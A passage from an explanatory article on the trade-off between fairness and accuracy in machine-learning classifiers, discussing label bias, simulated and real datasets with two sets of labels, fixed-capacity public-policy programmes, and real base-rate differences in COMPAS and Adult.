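|---|---|---|
| All 20 overlooked people | 100% → 90% | 90% → 100% |
| 10 overlooked and 10 unqualified people | 100% → 90% | 90% → 90% |
| A random 20 of the 70 rejected people | 100% → 90% | 90% → 85.7% on average |
| 20 unqualified people, if the assessors had overlooked nobody | 100% → 90% | 100% → 90% |

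If the employer finds all the overlooked people, true accuracy rises by ten points while recorded accuracy falls by ten. Recorded accuracy falls by the same amount if the assessors were right about everyone, but then the loss is real. True accuracy rises only if most of the predictions that the constraint changes were wrong. It isn't enough for the groups to be equally qualified, because choosing at random from group B lowers true accuracy even when half of each group is qualified.

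Real models need less label bias than this, because many people have scores close to the cut-off. Let p be the probability that someone with certain inputs has a positive recorded label. Let e be the share of negative labels that are wrong among people with those inputs, and assume that all positive labels are right. The true probability of a positive outcome is then p + (1 − p) × e. Changing a negative prediction to a positive one raises true accuracy if this exceeds one half, which means

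e > (0.5 − p) / (1 − p).

At p = 0.4, more than 17% of the negative labels have to be wrong. At p = 0.1, the figure is 44%.

Label bias also undermines equalized odds itself, because the error rates are calculated from the recorded labels. The employer's original model matches every recorded label, so it satisfies equalized odds on those labels. But it accepts only 30 of the 50 qualified people in group B, so its true positive rate on the true labels is 60%. Bao and colleagues cite work showing that enforcing fairness with labels like these can make both accuracy and fairness worse on the true labels. The demographic parity gap doesn't depend on labels, so label bias affects only the accuracy cost of demographic parity.

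### Simulated labels

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan criticized researchers for citing biased labels as a reason to build fair models and then using the same labels to evaluate them. They argue that if a sensitive attribute is unrelated to the true label, a model that gives two groups different positive rates must have the wrong rate for at least one of them, so correcting the rates can improve accuracy. They acknowledge that an improvement isn't guaranteed, since random predictions also satisfy parity.

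To test this, they needed data with both true and biased labels. They treated the rearrest labels in COMPAS as the truth, dropped some people so that both groups had the same base rate, and then changed some labels to disadvantage one group. They trained the models on the biased labels and measured performance with a weighted F1 score rather than accuracy.

The fairer models sometimes scored lower than the unconstrained model on the biased labels, as in most published comparisons. They scored higher on the unbiased labels, and their lead grew as the bias increased.

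Wick and colleagues then repeated the test without equalizing the base rates. With little label bias, fairness lowered the score even on the unbiased labels. The fairer models scored higher only when the researchers added enough label bias. Whether fairness raised or lowered the score therefore depended on whether label bias outweighed any real difference between the groups.

The experiment can't show how much bias real labels contain, because Wick and colleagues chose the amount themselves. The NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) also include a complaint about the lack of real data. One reviewer also objected that the paper's proposed method, which enforces parity on additional unlabelled data, assumes those data are fair.

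The right remedy depends on the type of bias. When Wick and colleagues distorted the selection of training examples instead of just the labels, reweighing and a fairness penalty on the training data both overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines this work and is more favourable to reweighing, finding that it corrects selection bias but not label bias. Either way, if reweighing works well on one kind of bias, that is weak evidence that it will correct another.

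### Noisier inputs and ideal data

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the labels are true, that base rates are equal across groups, and that the inputs are less informative for a disadvantaged group. They focus on equal opportunity. In their example, an employer selects people by exam score. Scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group.

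The most accurate cut-off is 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged one. If the advantaged group keeps its cut-off, equal opportunity requires lowering the disadvantaged group's to 2. Dutta and colleagues then imagine ideal data in which unqualified people average 0 in both groups. They measure accuracy with an approximation from information theory, but the table shows percentages for the disadvantaged group calculated directly from the normal curves.

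| Cut-off for the disadvantaged group | True positive rate | Accuracy on actual scores | Accuracy on ideal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, the most accurate | 93.3% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| 2, required by equal opportunity | 97.7% | 90.9% | 97.7% |

The fair cut-off lowers accuracy by 2.4 points on the actual scores and raises it by 1.4 points on the ideal scores. Dutta and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, ideal data of this kind always exist. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy against ideal data.

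This argument is weaker than the one about biased labels. Such data always exist, so we can't learn anything about a particular dataset from the fact that they do, and more than one version may fit. The employer also has to decide about people with the actual scores, and if the labels are true, the fair cut-off leads to more wrong decisions about them.

Better information can reduce this loss. Suppose the employer adds a second test for the disadvantaged group, on which qualified people average 2 and unqualified people average 1. The best rule that keeps the true positive rate at 97.7% is then 92.7% accurate instead of 90.9%, and the accuracy loss falls from 2.4 to 1.6 points. Dutta and colleagues prove that extra inputs help exactly when they contain information about the label that the existing inputs don't.

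### A test on real data with two sets of labels

A few datasets contain both a biased label and a better one. Defrance and colleagues used one of these, SchoolPerformance, which describes 856 students. The biased label is a person's guess about whether a student would succeed, based on some of the student's characteristics. The better label is the student's actual result, which may still contain some bias.

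They trained models on the human guesses with ten fairness methods, using five random splits. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so a ranking based on biased labels can favour the wrong method.

This is the most direct evidence that the effect can occur outside simulations, but it comes from one small dataset. If 30% of the students were in the test set, a measured accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. The guesses are also people's predictions from limited information, so they may be more biased than an arrest or repayment record. None of the four datasets has a second label of this kind, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

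### Small losses when places are limited

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, give a different reason to doubt that fairness has to be expensive. They measured performance against recorded labels, as most studies do, and still found almost no loss. Their four tasks were:

- choosing 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental health outreach to prevent a return to jail
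- choosing apartment buildings in San Jose, California, for safety inspections
- choosing 10,000 students in El Salvador who were at risk of dropping out
- choosing 1,000 school projects on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose that were at risk of going unfunded

Each programme can help only a fixed number of people or projects, so the researchers measured precision among those selected. They set a separate threshold for each group to equalize true positive rates while keeping the total number selected the same. They chose the thresholds using data from one period and tested them on data from a later one, as a real programme would have to.

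With the original models, the true positive rate in the mental health task was about 50% higher for White people than for non-White people, and the disparity among students reached 250%. The thresholds greatly reduced these disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any task. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but their small size is stronger evidence, since tests on only a few time periods can easily miss a small loss.

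If a programme selects 5% of people, a one-point loss of precision lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Precision is therefore a stricter measure than accuracy here, and a loss of less than one point is a good result.

The study shows that true positive rates can be equalized at a fixed number of selections with little loss of precision, measured against the recorded labels. Demographic parity or full equalized odds could reduce precision more. The labels in these tasks may also be biased, since a return to jail depends partly on policing, and the study does not establish whether they are right.

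### When the groups really differ

If base rates truly differ, a perfect predictor has to make errors to satisfy demographic parity, and correcting the labels can't remove that loss. Wick and colleagues accept this and say their conclusions don't apply where their assumption fails. Adult is the clearest case among the four datasets. Far more men than women in the 1994 survey earned over $50,000, so someone who needs correct income predictions loses accuracy under parity. The income difference may result from discrimination, but predicting a high income for a woman with a low income is still an error.

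Such differences remain in newer data. Ding and colleagues used gradient boosting and found a true positive rate 11.5 percentage points higher for White than for Black people in their reconstruction of Adult, and 14.8 points higher in the 2018 data. They attribute this to persistent social inequality.

COMPAS is harder to judge. Its rearrest rates are 52% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Assuming every rearrest followed a real offence, the two groups could have reoffended at equal rates if White reoffenders were 25% less likely than Black reoffenders to be arrested. If the difference in arrest risk were smaller, part of the gap in base rates would be real, and so would part of the accuracy cost.

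Bao and colleagues mention sensitivity analysis as one response to this uncertainty. A researcher assumes different amounts of label bias and checks how the results change. On COMPAS, for example, the reject option added at most 0.14 errors on average for each prediction it changed. That corresponds to people with about a 43% chance of rearrest on one side of the cut-off and 57% on the other. By the formula above, newly flagging a White defendant at 43% would be right more often than wrong if over 12% of similar defendants without a rearrest had reoffended. COMPAS doesn't record offences that didn't lead to an arrest, so it can't show whether the true share is above 12%.
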